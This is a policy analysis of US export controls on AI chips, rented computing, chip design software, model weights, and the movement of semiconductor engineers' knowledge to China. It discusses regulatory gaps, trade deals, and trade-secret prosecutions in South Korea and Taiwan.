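A Chinese laboratory can stay below the threshold in many places at once, because the limit applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, not to the customer's worldwide total. Ten separate sites with 757 H100s each would give it 7,570 chips without a licence. These would be less useful for training a large model than 7,570 chips in one building, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and ordinary connections between cities are much too slow for the usual methods. Ten small clusters would do nearly as well as a large one for smaller experiments, answering users' questions or producing training data, because the sites would hardly need to communicate.

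Data centres count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This clearly covers an operator that splits one cluster across three buildings on the same campus. It is harder to apply if the sites belong to three operators who are unaware of each other and the customer joins them with its own software. Methods for training one model across distant clusters that exchange data only occasionally already exist and are improving. No operator in such an arrangement would know that its site was part of a larger cluster, so none would have the knowledge that the section requires.

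Ownership is easier to hide than a shipment of servers. The section covers indirect access, so a Chinese firm cannot lawfully have a Singaporean middleman rent 5,000 chips and pass on the access. But the data centre sees only the middleman's name, address and bank account, and has to find out who is behind the rental. A company may also be able to avoid the restriction legally. If its Chinese founders set up a new parent company in Singapore and really run the business from there, it may no longer be headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent, whatever connections its engineers have. BIS could tighten the test by looking at shareholders and staff, but the test would then cover many ordinary international companies.

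BIS can put some pressure on governments that tolerate evasion. It says it will monitor their countries, and it threatens import restrictions, stricter licensing and the blacklisting of companies. These threats should make a government in South-East Asia take the rule seriously, but they don't help it find out who is behind a particular customer.

**Data centres on American soil.** The rule's section applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas. Nanos and his co-authors point out that Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. It seems perverse to forbid the same arrangement in Johor, Malaysia.

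Allowing foreign customers to rent chips in American data centres is partly defensible, because American courts could order a data centre to hand over records or cut off a customer within hours. A Chinese laboratory might also hesitate to put its best model on a machine that the US government could seize. But the computing is just as useful to the customer while access lasts. The Remote Access Security Act would be a more natural way to deal with this, because it targets access rather than the movement of chips.

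A Chinese company that pays to use an American model over the internet is also using American chips, though it has no control over them. This might literally count as indirect access to computing power, though few customers' questions would tie up anything like 757 chips. The company can still gain a good deal by putting thousands of questions to a strong model and training its own on the answers. This technique, called distillation, saves much of the computing that the company would otherwise have to rent. American AI companies restrict distillation in their terms of use and try to block it, but the chip rule does not address it.

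The gap for data centres in the United States looks the most serious in theory, because a laboratory could use it openly and at full scale, but it is also the easiest for the US government to monitor. In practice, small unlinked sites are probably the greater problem for everyday uses such as serving customers, and hidden ownership for training.

### How much Chinese laboratories relied on renting

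The available figures show that renting was a large business, but they don't show what share of Chinese AI training it supported. Carnegie counted more than $21 billion of investment by big cloud companies in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and expected much of the computing to serve Chinese customers. It also counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that called Malaysian data centres a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies.

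Introl reports that Chinese firms rented access to more than 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips offshore. At 40,000 TPP each, they total about 92 million TPP, more than seven times the new threshold, so a deal of that size at one site would now need a licence.

Chinese laboratories also use chips made in China, older Nvidia chips bought legally, and smuggled chips. A laboratory that loses its rented chips can use these instead, so even a complete record of rental contracts would not show how much the rule will slow it down.

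The commercial effects are easier to see. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). Nanos and colleagues describe the disruptions behind such figures, citing a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for their projects on hold.

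These reports show that the rule frightened suppliers and lenders, who stopped well before the February deadline. They don't isolate the effect of the restriction on renting, because the same document also introduced licence requirements for five more countries, which would have interrupted shipments to South-East Asia anyway. Lost business is also a poor measure of lost capability, because some orders may resume once companies have licences and some chips may go to customers in other countries.

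SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move their training to China and run their finished models overseas. Training needs one large cluster, which a data centre abroad can no longer provide without a licence, but a laboratory can answer users from many small sites, which would fit the gaps in the rule.

### Leverage or loophole

Defenders of renting say it gives the United States a hold over Chinese companies that a sale does not, because a tenant can lose access overnight while a buyer keeps the chip. The rent also goes to companies that buy American hardware, and a Chinese laboratory that can rent from them has less reason to put up with the faults of Chinese chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study of 2 December 2026 by a research firm that specialises in China, attributes a broader form of this argument to Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang. On this view, tighter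 controls speed up China's progress towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing. Parekh adds that the Malaysian route was mostly a system that the US government had chosen for good reasons.

The case for restricting rented access is that the controls exist to limit what Chinese companies can compute, whoever owns the chips. The threat of cutting off a tenant also gives limited leverage. A laboratory copies a model's weights to its own computers when training ends, so closing its account afterwards delays only the next model. The long contracts also make Washington less likely to act, because local operators, their banks and their American suppliers would all lose money.

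Rhodium tried to put numbers on the choice. In one scenario the United States takes a more commercial approach and channels Chinese renting through the big American cloud companies. In the other it strictly enforces controls on remote access and smuggling, and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The study then estimates how many times more computing power the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese firms can use:

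| Policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave a larger American lead in both columns. Defenders of renting argue that the choice of policy itself affects how quickly Chinese production grows, so the upper left figure should be compared with the lower right. Both are 5. On Rhodium's estimates, then, the two policies would end up level in 2030 even if strict controls were the whole reason for China's success in making chips. Before that, strict controls would have given a much larger lead, at 12 times in 2027 against 7 times under the commercial approach. Renting would be the better policy by this measure only if strict controls had a still stronger effect on Chinese industry.

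The figures are one firm's projections, and the strict scenario includes much more than the November rule. The figures also leave out any value leverage might have in other negotiations. Still, given these figures, the burden of proof is on those who want renting to continue freely.

The value of an early lead depends on whether AI systems, which already help to build their successors, will soon do so without human help, and whether whoever gets there first will pull decisively ahead. Rhodium places this question at the centre of the debate. If both happen, the computing available in 2027 matters far more than the balance in 2030, and Washington should restrict renting now. If progress stays gradual, a few years of Chinese dependence on rented chips could be worth more than a temporary lead.

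The case-by-case review in section 744.24 would let BIS approve rentals with conditions. It could license a rental for six months at a time, cap the number of chips, require the operator to keep records of large training runs, and refuse to renew if the customer broke the terms. This would give the United States most of the leverage that defenders of renting say it provides, and which the United States never had while renting needed no permission. BIS, which did not write the rule, would also need officials who can interpret the records. Operators that were already serving large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to find out what BIS will approve.

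## Controlling chip software, design tools and model weights

AI chips need software to run, whether the user owns or rents them, and engineers need other software to design them. A government that could withhold this software would keep some control over chips already exported. US export law covers software but excludes most publicly available software, and a licence requirement cannot recall copies people already have.

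### How export law classifies software

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines sending a program abroad as an export, even by download. Showing source code (the form that programmers write and read) to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, but showing them object code (the form that a computer runs) does not.

A supplier can work out whether it needs a licence in roughly this order:

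1. Check whether the software is already published. The regulations don't apply to software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, for example from a public website. Encryption software has to meet extra conditions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sets separately.
2. Find the software's entry on the Commerce Control List. Goods, software and technical information have separate entries that refer to one another. Advanced AI chips are in entry 3A090, and entry 3D001 covers software for developing or producing them.
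3. Check the destination, the customer and the use. Even software without an entry of its own generally needs a licence if it is going to a company on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations, or to a weapons programme.

The rules can also apply to foreign-made software. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending Huawei about $72 million of sensors and automotive software without a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), Bosch shipped these foreign-made products from outside the United States, but US law covered them because they relied on American technology.

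The words "developing or producing" in the second step matter a good deal, because most of the software that comes with a chip is for using it:

| Software | Position under US export law |
|---|---|
| Firmware and drivers | The chip-related entry probably doesn't cover them, since they run chips and don't help to make them |
| Nvidia's CUDA | Much the same, and anyone can download it free |
| Chip design tools | On the control list, with a licence requirement that depends on the tool and the buyer |
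| Unpublished model weights | No entry of their own since November 2026, but the limits on customers and uses still apply |
| Published model weights | Outside the regulations |

### Drivers and CUDA

A driver lets a computer's operating system communicate with a chip. CUDA sits above the driver and provides programming tools and ready-made routines that AI developers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. Developers have written AI software for CUDA since long before the export controls, so a competing chip needs either its own versions of those routines or a way to translate programs written for CUDA.

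CUDA's legal position isn't entirely clear. Nvidia gives it away, but its licence limits redistribution, so CUDA may not count as published in the strict sense. Software packages with encryption functions have their own entries on the control list. The November 2026 rule on rented chips also covers associated software, as Morrison Foerster notes, but only in the transactions the rule restricts.

BIS could write a control-list entry for CUDA, but it would probably gain little. Chinese companies already have copies, which would keep working on the chips they were made for. New generations of chips need new versions, but those chips already need a licence. The restriction would therefore mainly hurt Chinese owners of older chips, whether legally sold or smuggled, who would miss later fixes and faster routines unless they got the files from a contact in another country, which they could do in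 an afternoon.

### The design-tool restriction of 2025

Electronic design automation tools turn an engineer's description of a circuit into a layout of billions of transistors, simulate it and check it against the factory's manufacturing rules. Nobody can do this by hand for a modern chip. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence dominate the market along with Siemens EDA, a German-owned business built on an American one. In April 2025 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua put the three companies' combined share of the Chinese market at more than 70%.

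Since 2022, BIS had required a licence for the most advanced tools, the software used to design chips with a new type of transistor called gate-all-around. Huawei and other companies on the Entity List could not freely buy the ordinary tools either, though most other Chinese companies could.

On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence by letter that the company now needed a licence to supply design software and related technology to anyone in China, or to Chinese military users anywhere. BIS can impose a licence requirement by private letter without publishing a rule, and the public learned the terms largely from press reports and the suppliers' statements to investors. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May. It withdrew its financial forecasts and, according to an internal letter that Reuters saw, told its staff in China to stop sales and services and accept no new orders. The halt included the Chinese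 offices of foreign companies.

Chinese customers could no longer make new purchases or get updates and technical support, including through Synopsys's support website. Siemens also blocked some access. But programs already on customers' computers generally worked until the current licence ran out. Contracts for design tools commonly last about three years. If their end dates were spread evenly, fewer than 4% would have expired in the 40 days before BIS reversed its decision. Engineers could therefore usually continue a design they had already started, though a software fault or a missing file from the supplier could still delay a project.

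BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, with immediate effect, as part of a trade deal. The United States had accused China of holding back rare earth minerals, which American manufacturers need for magnets, and had responded by restricting exports of design tools, jet engine parts and ethane. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more mineral exports, and the United States agreed to lift its measures. All three suppliers then restored access. The older restrictions on advanced tools and listed companies stayed in place.

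The restriction may well have helped as a bargaining measure. It was too brief to test whether losing the tools would set back Chinese chip design, because any setback would take a year or more to become visible. The harm to Synopsys, an American supplier, appeared sooner. In September 2025 the company blamed weak results partly on the disruption to new design projects in China, and its shares lost about a third of their value in a day, though there were other causes, including trouble at a large customer.

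President Trump threatened in October 2025 to control exports of "any and all critical software" to China after another dispute over minerals, but dropped the plan within weeks when the two governments reached a truce. If restrictions are always open to negotiation, Chinese companies have reason to keep buying American tools during the truce and to fund alternatives in case it ends.

BIS can also enforce the ordinary licence rules for these tools. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for supplying a Chinese military university under another name. Such a case is easier to prove than one about a free download because the supplier keeps records of its customers. Even so, the agreement came about ten years after the sales began in 2015.

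### Controlling permission to run a program

A customer usually needs a software key as well as the program itself. For a design tool, the arrangement works roughly like this:

1. The vendor issues a signed file that states which tools the customer may use, how many people may use them at once and when permission ends.
2. The customer installs the file on a licence server in its own building.
3. When an engineer opens the program, it asks that server for permission. If the date has passed or all the places are in use, the program refuses to start.

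A vendor may issue a new software key years after delivering the program it unlocks. From 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) classifies a key in the same way as the software it unlocks, and gives design tools as one reason for the change. If the vendor needs a licence to export the program, it also needs one to send the key. A key for hardware gets the classification of the corresponding software.

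WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's analysis, describes the change as treating licence keys as new exports of the software they unlock. Suppose a Shanghai company bought a design tool in 2024, when no export licence was needed, and BIS put the company on the Entity List in 2026. The vendor could not renew the key in 2027 without an export licence, even though the company already had the program. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* therefore advises vendors to check renewals as well as first sales.

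A vendor that already holds an export licence for the program may send the key under that licence, and the customer can use that version until the export licence expires. Upgrades aren't included. The provision also doesn't cover keys that add features to a product already in use, which BIS handles under older policies.

How soon a vendor can stop a program depends on how the customer runs it:

| How the customer runs the program | What the vendor can do |
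|---|---|
| On the vendor's own server | Close the account at once |
| On a computer that regularly asks the vendor for permission | Refuse the next request |
| With a dated key on the customer's own server | Wait for the key to expire, then refuse another |
| With a permanent key | Withhold updates and support |
| Without any key | Nothing about the copies already made |

The law is weak when a vendor hosts the software, even though the vendor then has the most practical control and could shut out a customer in minutes. Under BIS's old opinions on cloud computing, hosted use need not count as an export, so a rule about exporting software or keys might not require the vendor to cut the customer off.

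Customers can also cheat by using counterfeit keys, which make a program behave as if the vendor had approved its use. Synopsys has gone to court over such keys. Using one would be a serious risk for a large chip company that wants to sell abroad, but a smaller risk for a Chinese military laboratory.

### The control on model weights

In January 2025 BIS applied export controls directly to AI model weights for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 for unpublished weights trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Sending them to most countries would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused.

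DeepSeek's V3 gives an idea of the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training at six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or fragment of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The threshold was about 30 times higher, so the control would not have applied to a closed American model of the same size. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it started that high because smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved nothing.

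The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US rules. But companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries could have stored their models in most places without an individual licence if they met security conditions. The rule put no new limits on foreign customers using the models over the internet.

The security conditions were probably the most useful part, because rules on how a laboratory guards its files in a data centre abroad could have made theft harder. Licensing probably mattered less, since American laboratories have little wish to give their best weights to Chinese competitors anyway, and a licence requirement doesn't stop theft.

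None of this took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies to make what Pillsbury calls "risk-based decisions" about complying. The repeal in November 2026 removed entry 4E091, and BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the rule.

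A US company still can't freely send unpublished weights to a business on the Entity List. It doesn't need a government order to close the account of a customer who only has access over the internet. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced in September 2025 that it would stop serving companies that were more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operated.

### Why published weights are outside

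BIS left published weights out of entry 4E091 because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. Small companies could build on them, and independent researchers could study their safety. BIS also thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and it knew of no open model above the 10²⁶ threshold.

The exemption also covered moderate retraining of a published model, and any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best published one. This was sensible because nobody needs to steal a model when an equally good one is free. But the rule didn't require the published model to be American, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened the US control by publishing a better one.

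The exclusion for published software also covers open-source design tools. OpenROAD, which began with Pentagon research money, can take a digital circuit from code to layout, and anyone may download it. To control such tools, BIS would have to narrow the exclusion. BIS would then probably face a constitutional challenge, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts have not yet settled whether model weights count as speech in the same way.

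The practical difficulty is larger, because V3's weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Once thousands of people have copies, a licence requirement restricts only those who choose to apply for a licence.

### Proposals against Chinese open models

In the other direction, Washington is worried about American companies that build on Chinese model weights. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, have used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

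Unlike a networked robot, a downloaded model can run on the user's own server without sending anything to its maker, so the worry is more about what the model does. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP, warns that a Chinese model's behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. It adds that developers can rename a model and build it into other products, which makes it much harder to find than a piece of telephone equipment. Replacing a model can take months.

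In November 2026, the government was considering a fairly mild response, which would require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, says it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

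Disclosing the use of Chinese models would cost little and might embarrass well-known brands into switching to others. It would work less well further down the supply chain, where a company may not know that its supplier's chatbot was built from a Chinese model.

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, says that the Commerce Department also examined adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List in 2025. The list restricts what people send to a company, not what they download from it, so the paper's claim that listing would effectively block American access to the laboratories' technology seems wrong, or at least much too strong. The Chinese developer Zhipu is already on the list, and the House committee complains that the weights of its newest model are freely available. As of October 2026, the government had not listed any laboratory for copying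 American models, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

An actual ban would need a different legal authority, probably the one used for the connected-vehicle rule. The Commerce Department could enforce the ban against a company such as Airbnb, but would struggle to enforce it against individuals such as students using their own laptops.

### Chinese substitutes

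Huawei's alternative to CUDA is CANN, the software layer for its Ascend AI chips, and the evidence on how well it works is mixed. In May 2025 Huawei researchers described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Three months later the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend to run the finished model. DeepSeek's experience is the better guide to what other laboratories faced at the time, because Huawei's own team knows its software better than any customer can.

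Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would make CANN open source, which would let customers find and fix faults themselves. In September, DeepSeek released an experimental model that supported Huawei's chips from launch. Zhipu, a laboratory outside Huawei, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware and software, though the model is far smaller than a leading language model. AI coding agents should also make it easier to move programs away from CUDA, since a developer can check automatically whether the new version gives the same results.

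Design tools are harder for China to replace. The leading Chinese supplier, Empyrean, had revenue of about $170 million in 2024, compared with $6.1 billion for Synopsys. Empyrean is strong in tools for analogue circuits and display panels, but doesn't offer a complete replacement for designing the most advanced digital chips. In October 2025 another Chinese company, Qiyunfang, attracted a lot of attention with two programs for drawing circuit diagrams and laying out circuit boards, tasks that are much easier than designing the chips themselves.

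Huawei has lacked ordinary access to new American design tools for years, but it still designed the 7-nanometre processor in its 2023 phone. It may have used old copies of American tools, Chinese tools or its own. A determined company with thousands of engineers can evidently manage without new American tools for some time, though a start-up with fifty engineers probably can't.

### Where withholding software works

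Design tools give the United States more leverage than any other software discussed here. The few good suppliers are all within reach of American law, and their license keys expire. Customers also need regular updates, because each new manufacturing process brings new rules that the tools must check designs against. An old version may still work for last year's chip but be useless for the next process. The pressure from a cutoff therefore builds over two or three years, so a cutoff works much better as a lasting restriction than in a trade dispute that ends in six weeks.

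This leverage also weakens each time Washington uses it, because every interruption gives Chinese chip companies a reason to try Empyrean's tools, and Empyrean needs demanding customers more than anything else to improve. If Washington wants to delay Chinese chip design, it would do better to restrict a few advanced tools permanently than to threaten all of them occasionally.

CUDA offers much less leverage. It has no licence key that can expire, copies are widespread, and the chips that most need new versions are already under export controls. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can withhold only later releases. That gives Chinese developers some leverage over American companies. The House committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced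 models. A company that already has the weights could keep running them, but it would have to find its next model elsewhere.

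## Controlling the movement of engineers and their knowledge

Engineers keep what they learned while using a chip design tool even if the vendor refuses to renew its licence key, and they take that knowledge with them when they change employer. The law can describe only some of this knowledge precisely enough to control it.

### Documents and skill

Every chip factory has a process recipe, which lists each manufacturing step with its equipment and settings. Samsung's recipe for one generation of DRAM, the working memory in computers, has about 600 steps. A company can license such a document, a thief can copy it, and a court can compare the copy with the original. *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) describes how a researcher wrote out the key information by hand in a 12-page notebook before he left Samsung for CXMT, now China's largest DRAM maker.

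Over years of working with the machines, engineers learn how to tell why half the chips failed and which of the 600 steps to suspect first. The recipe doesn't include this knowledge, and most of it is unwritten. A rival can get it only by hiring the engineers or by making the same mistakes itself.

Under trade-secret law, broadly, the employer owns its secrets and the worker keeps their general skill. The boundary is blurred because an engineer can leave with a secret that a physical search would not detect, such as a furnace temperature they remember.

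| Legal tool | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed export rule | Employers in the United States that show controlled technology to foreign staff | Most work on advanced chips, and green card holders |
| US persons rule | Americans and US residents who supply or service tools for advanced Chinese plants | Foreigners outside the United States |
| Trade-secret law | People who take or use secrets, if a court can get hold of them | People with skill but no secrets, and defendants in China |
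| Limits on changing employer | Staff who have recently left | Retired staff, and anyone whose limit has expired |
| South Korean and Taiwanese core-technology laws | People who leak technologies on a government list | Leaks of anything not on the list |
| Dutch and EU export rules | Companies and people who send controlled technology abroad | Former staff who take only their skill |

### Deemed exports

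Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* justify this on the grounds that there is "no more effective way" to disclose design know-how than to work side by side. An employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology to the employee's home country.

Under the rule, a person's country is that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer from Shanghai who has become Canadian counts as Canadian, and one with a US green card is exempt. Hiring someone needs no export licence, even if they used to work for an organisation on BIS's blacklist. But if they are only on sabbatical from that organisation, BIS treats whatever they learn as passed to the organisation.

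The rule mostly doesn't apply to advanced chips. When BIS introduced its broad chip controls in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports from them, and eCFR's *Regional stability*, the relevant part of the regulations, still contained the exemption in June 2026. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in California can therefore study technology that their employer could not email to Beijing without a licence. Some older controls still apply to such staff. In September 2024 BIS also began requiring companies to get a licence before showing gate-all-around transistor technology to newly hired Chinese nationals, while a general licence covers those they already employed.

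*BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk* (2024), an audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, examined the exemption. BIS officials told the auditors that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese staff would unlawfully send technology home, and that companies had every reason to guard their own secrets. The auditors did not dispute the decision, but they found that BIS had no programme to check whether the companies' safeguards worked. BIS at first rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for reducing the risk, but accepted it in August 2024 and promised more outreach to companies. This is a weak remedy because outreach doesn't test the safeguards.

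An engineer who returns to China and shares controlled American technology there can still break US law. To enforce that law, however, BIS would have to find out what the engineer said in a meeting in China and then get the engineer into an American court.

### The US persons rule

The October 2022 controls also included a rule that applies to people rather than goods. It covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone else in the United States. Ordinary export controls already covered American tools, so the rule deals with foreign-made ones. Under eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, these people need a licence, which BIS will normally refuse, to authorise the shipment of such tools to a Chinese company's advanced chip plant, or to deliver or service them.

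The rule exempts clerical work and anything not directly related to supplying or servicing a specific item. An American can therefore probably advise an advanced Chinese plant on how to organise its shifts without breaking the rule, but advice on the settings of a Dutch machine is a harder case, because "item" in the regulations includes technical information. The same section is much broader for weapons programmes and military intelligence, where it covers any employment that the person knows may help them.

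BIS narrowed the rule in October 2023. It no longer applies to individuals who work for companies based in the United States or a list of partner countries, unless a Chinese company owns most of the employer. Under this rule, an American who works for ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, may repair one of them in an advanced Chinese plant, but would need a licence to do the same work if employed by the plant. Other American and Dutch rules may still forbid the ASML employee's repair.

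The rule does not apply to Korean, Taiwanese or Dutch engineers outside the United States, and an American can escape it by giving up citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, was an American citizen when the rule came out, but AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed his nationality as Chinese.

### What the plants did after the withdrawals

The rule took effect on 12 October 2022, and companies reacted within days. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the three big American toolmakers, had begun withdrawing staff from YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, or were about to. According to The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022), the toolmakers also withdrew support staff from CXMT and SMIC,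 and Lam estimated that the restrictions could cost it up to $2.5 billion in 2023.

Fortune (2022) reported that ASML told its American staff to stop all dealings with Chinese customers, and that the Chinese toolmaker Naura told employees with US nationality to stop work on research projects. An ASML memo seen by the South China Morning Post shows that the company was still working out which plants the rule covered. Companies evidently withdrew staff before they fully understood the rule, so the early withdrawals probably went further than the law required.

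Some Americans employed directly by the plants also left. Semiconductor Digest published a consultancy's account of a wave of resignations at YMTC, CXMT and two smaller organisations, but it gave no numbers.

The new equipment controls took effect at the same time, so it is hard to tell what effect the loss of people had by itself. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that the American suppliers had stopped sending YMTC tools for flash memory with 128 or more layers. The suppliers could keep supplying the Chinese plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC for a year without a licence. BIS later extended that exemption but has since ended it, and those plants now need licences too.

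BIS put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, and the company reportedly cut about a tenth of its workforce soon afterwards. But by early 2025 analysts had taken apart a YMTC chip with around 270 layers, more than twice the threshold. CXMT, which BIS did not blacklist in 2022, grew faster. Its share of the world DRAM market rose from 1% in 2022 to 7.6% in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by Son and his co-authors. Financial News (2026) reported in May that CXMT's revenue was about eight times that of a year earlier, though a worldwide memory shortage accounts for some of the increase.

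The withdrawal of foreign technicians did not stop either company. It may have delayed them by a year or more, and it gave them a strong reason to train their own. Nobody can say how long the delay was, because there is no comparable plant that kept its American engineers.

### Trade-secret law and employment contracts

A company that loses trade secrets can sue, and in serious cases the state can prosecute. The owner has to show that the information was secret, that the owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant took or used it improperly.

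Courts have much more power over companies that do business in their country than over those in China. An employee of the American memory maker Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary downloaded about 900 confidential documents before joining UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. UMC was developing DRAM with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. In the United States, UMC admitted trade-secret theft and paid $60 million, while Fujian Jinhua was acquitted.

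Non-compete clauses can keep engineers from joining competitors for a while. Taiwanese law limits them to two years and requires the former employer to pay compensation. California, where all three big American toolmakers have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce them. Confidentiality clauses last longer, but to enforce one, the employer has to discover that someone has broken it.

### South Korea's cases against CXMT's recruits

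South Korea keeps a list of "national core technologies" and punishes leaking them abroad more severely than ordinary theft of secrets. The list includes Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process, which took the company five years and more than $1 billion to develop.

Courts have so far sentenced two former Samsung employees in the main cases. The first is a department head surnamed Kim, whom prosecutors charged in 2024. Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case* reports that he was first sentenced to seven years, reduced to six on appeal, before the Supreme Court ordered a retrial because disclosing secrets is a separate crime from using them. On 23 April 2026 the Seoul High Court gave him six years and four months. It also fined him 200 million won (about $145,000), although prosecutors said he had received assets worth tens of billions of won, according to Asia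 Business Daily's *Semiconductor Technology Leak to China*.

The second is a 56-year-old former Samsung researcher surnamed Jeon. Yang (2026), in *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*, reported that a lower court sentenced him to seven years in prison on 21 April 2026. CXMT had paid him about 2.9 billion won (just under $2 million) over six years. Prosecutors charged him and nine others in December 2025, and Reuters described five of the ten as being in custody. The outcome for most of the others is not yet public.

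Jeon testified in August 2026 that CXMT had no basic laboratory when he joined and never planned to do its own research, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026). He said its executives wanted Samsung's recipe from the start. 채's *100% 삼성 것* ("100% Samsung's", 2026) reports that in September a former Samsung department head, appealing against his sentence, admitted for the first time that CXMT's process was Samsung's. The admission fits the documents, though a defendant may hope that making one will earn him a lighter sentence. Prosecutors say that CXMT's materials matched Samsung's by 98.2%, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*.

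The list of protected technologies also has gaps. A court sentenced a former employee of SK hynix, Samsung's Korean rival, to 18 months for leaking secrets. But it acquitted him over documents on hybrid bonding, a method of joining stacked memory chips, because the technology did not fully meet the government's definition of "advanced technology" (Asia Business Daily, *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*). This gap matters because high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, is expected to use hybrid bonding.

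The law also works slowly. The notebook left Samsung in 2016, but South Korean intelligence didn't ask prosecutors to investigate until May 2023. Son and his co-authors want courts to be able to forbid the use of leaked technology before anyone has been charged. Such an order might help against a factory in Korea, but a factory in Hefei could ignore it. Some lawyers think Samsung could use the sworn testimony to seek an American import ban on CXMT's chips, and that threat would probably worry CXMT more.

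### Taiwan

Taiwan tries to stop Chinese companies from recruiting its engineers illegally, as well as trying to stop leaks of technology. Chinese companies need permission to operate in Taiwan, and investigators say that many get round this by posing as Taiwanese or foreign firms. In March 2025 the Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC, for suspected illegal poaching of engineers. It had searched 34 places and questioned 90 people. Illegal recruiting carries much lighter penalties than stealing core technology.

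The best-known Taiwanese case involved a Japanese toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, not China. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people over secrets of TSMC's most advanced process, the 2-nanometre. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit and kept asking former colleagues for confidential information so that his new employer could win more orders from TSMC. *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026) describes the verdicts of 27 April 2026 as the first under Taiwan's 2022 law on core technologies.

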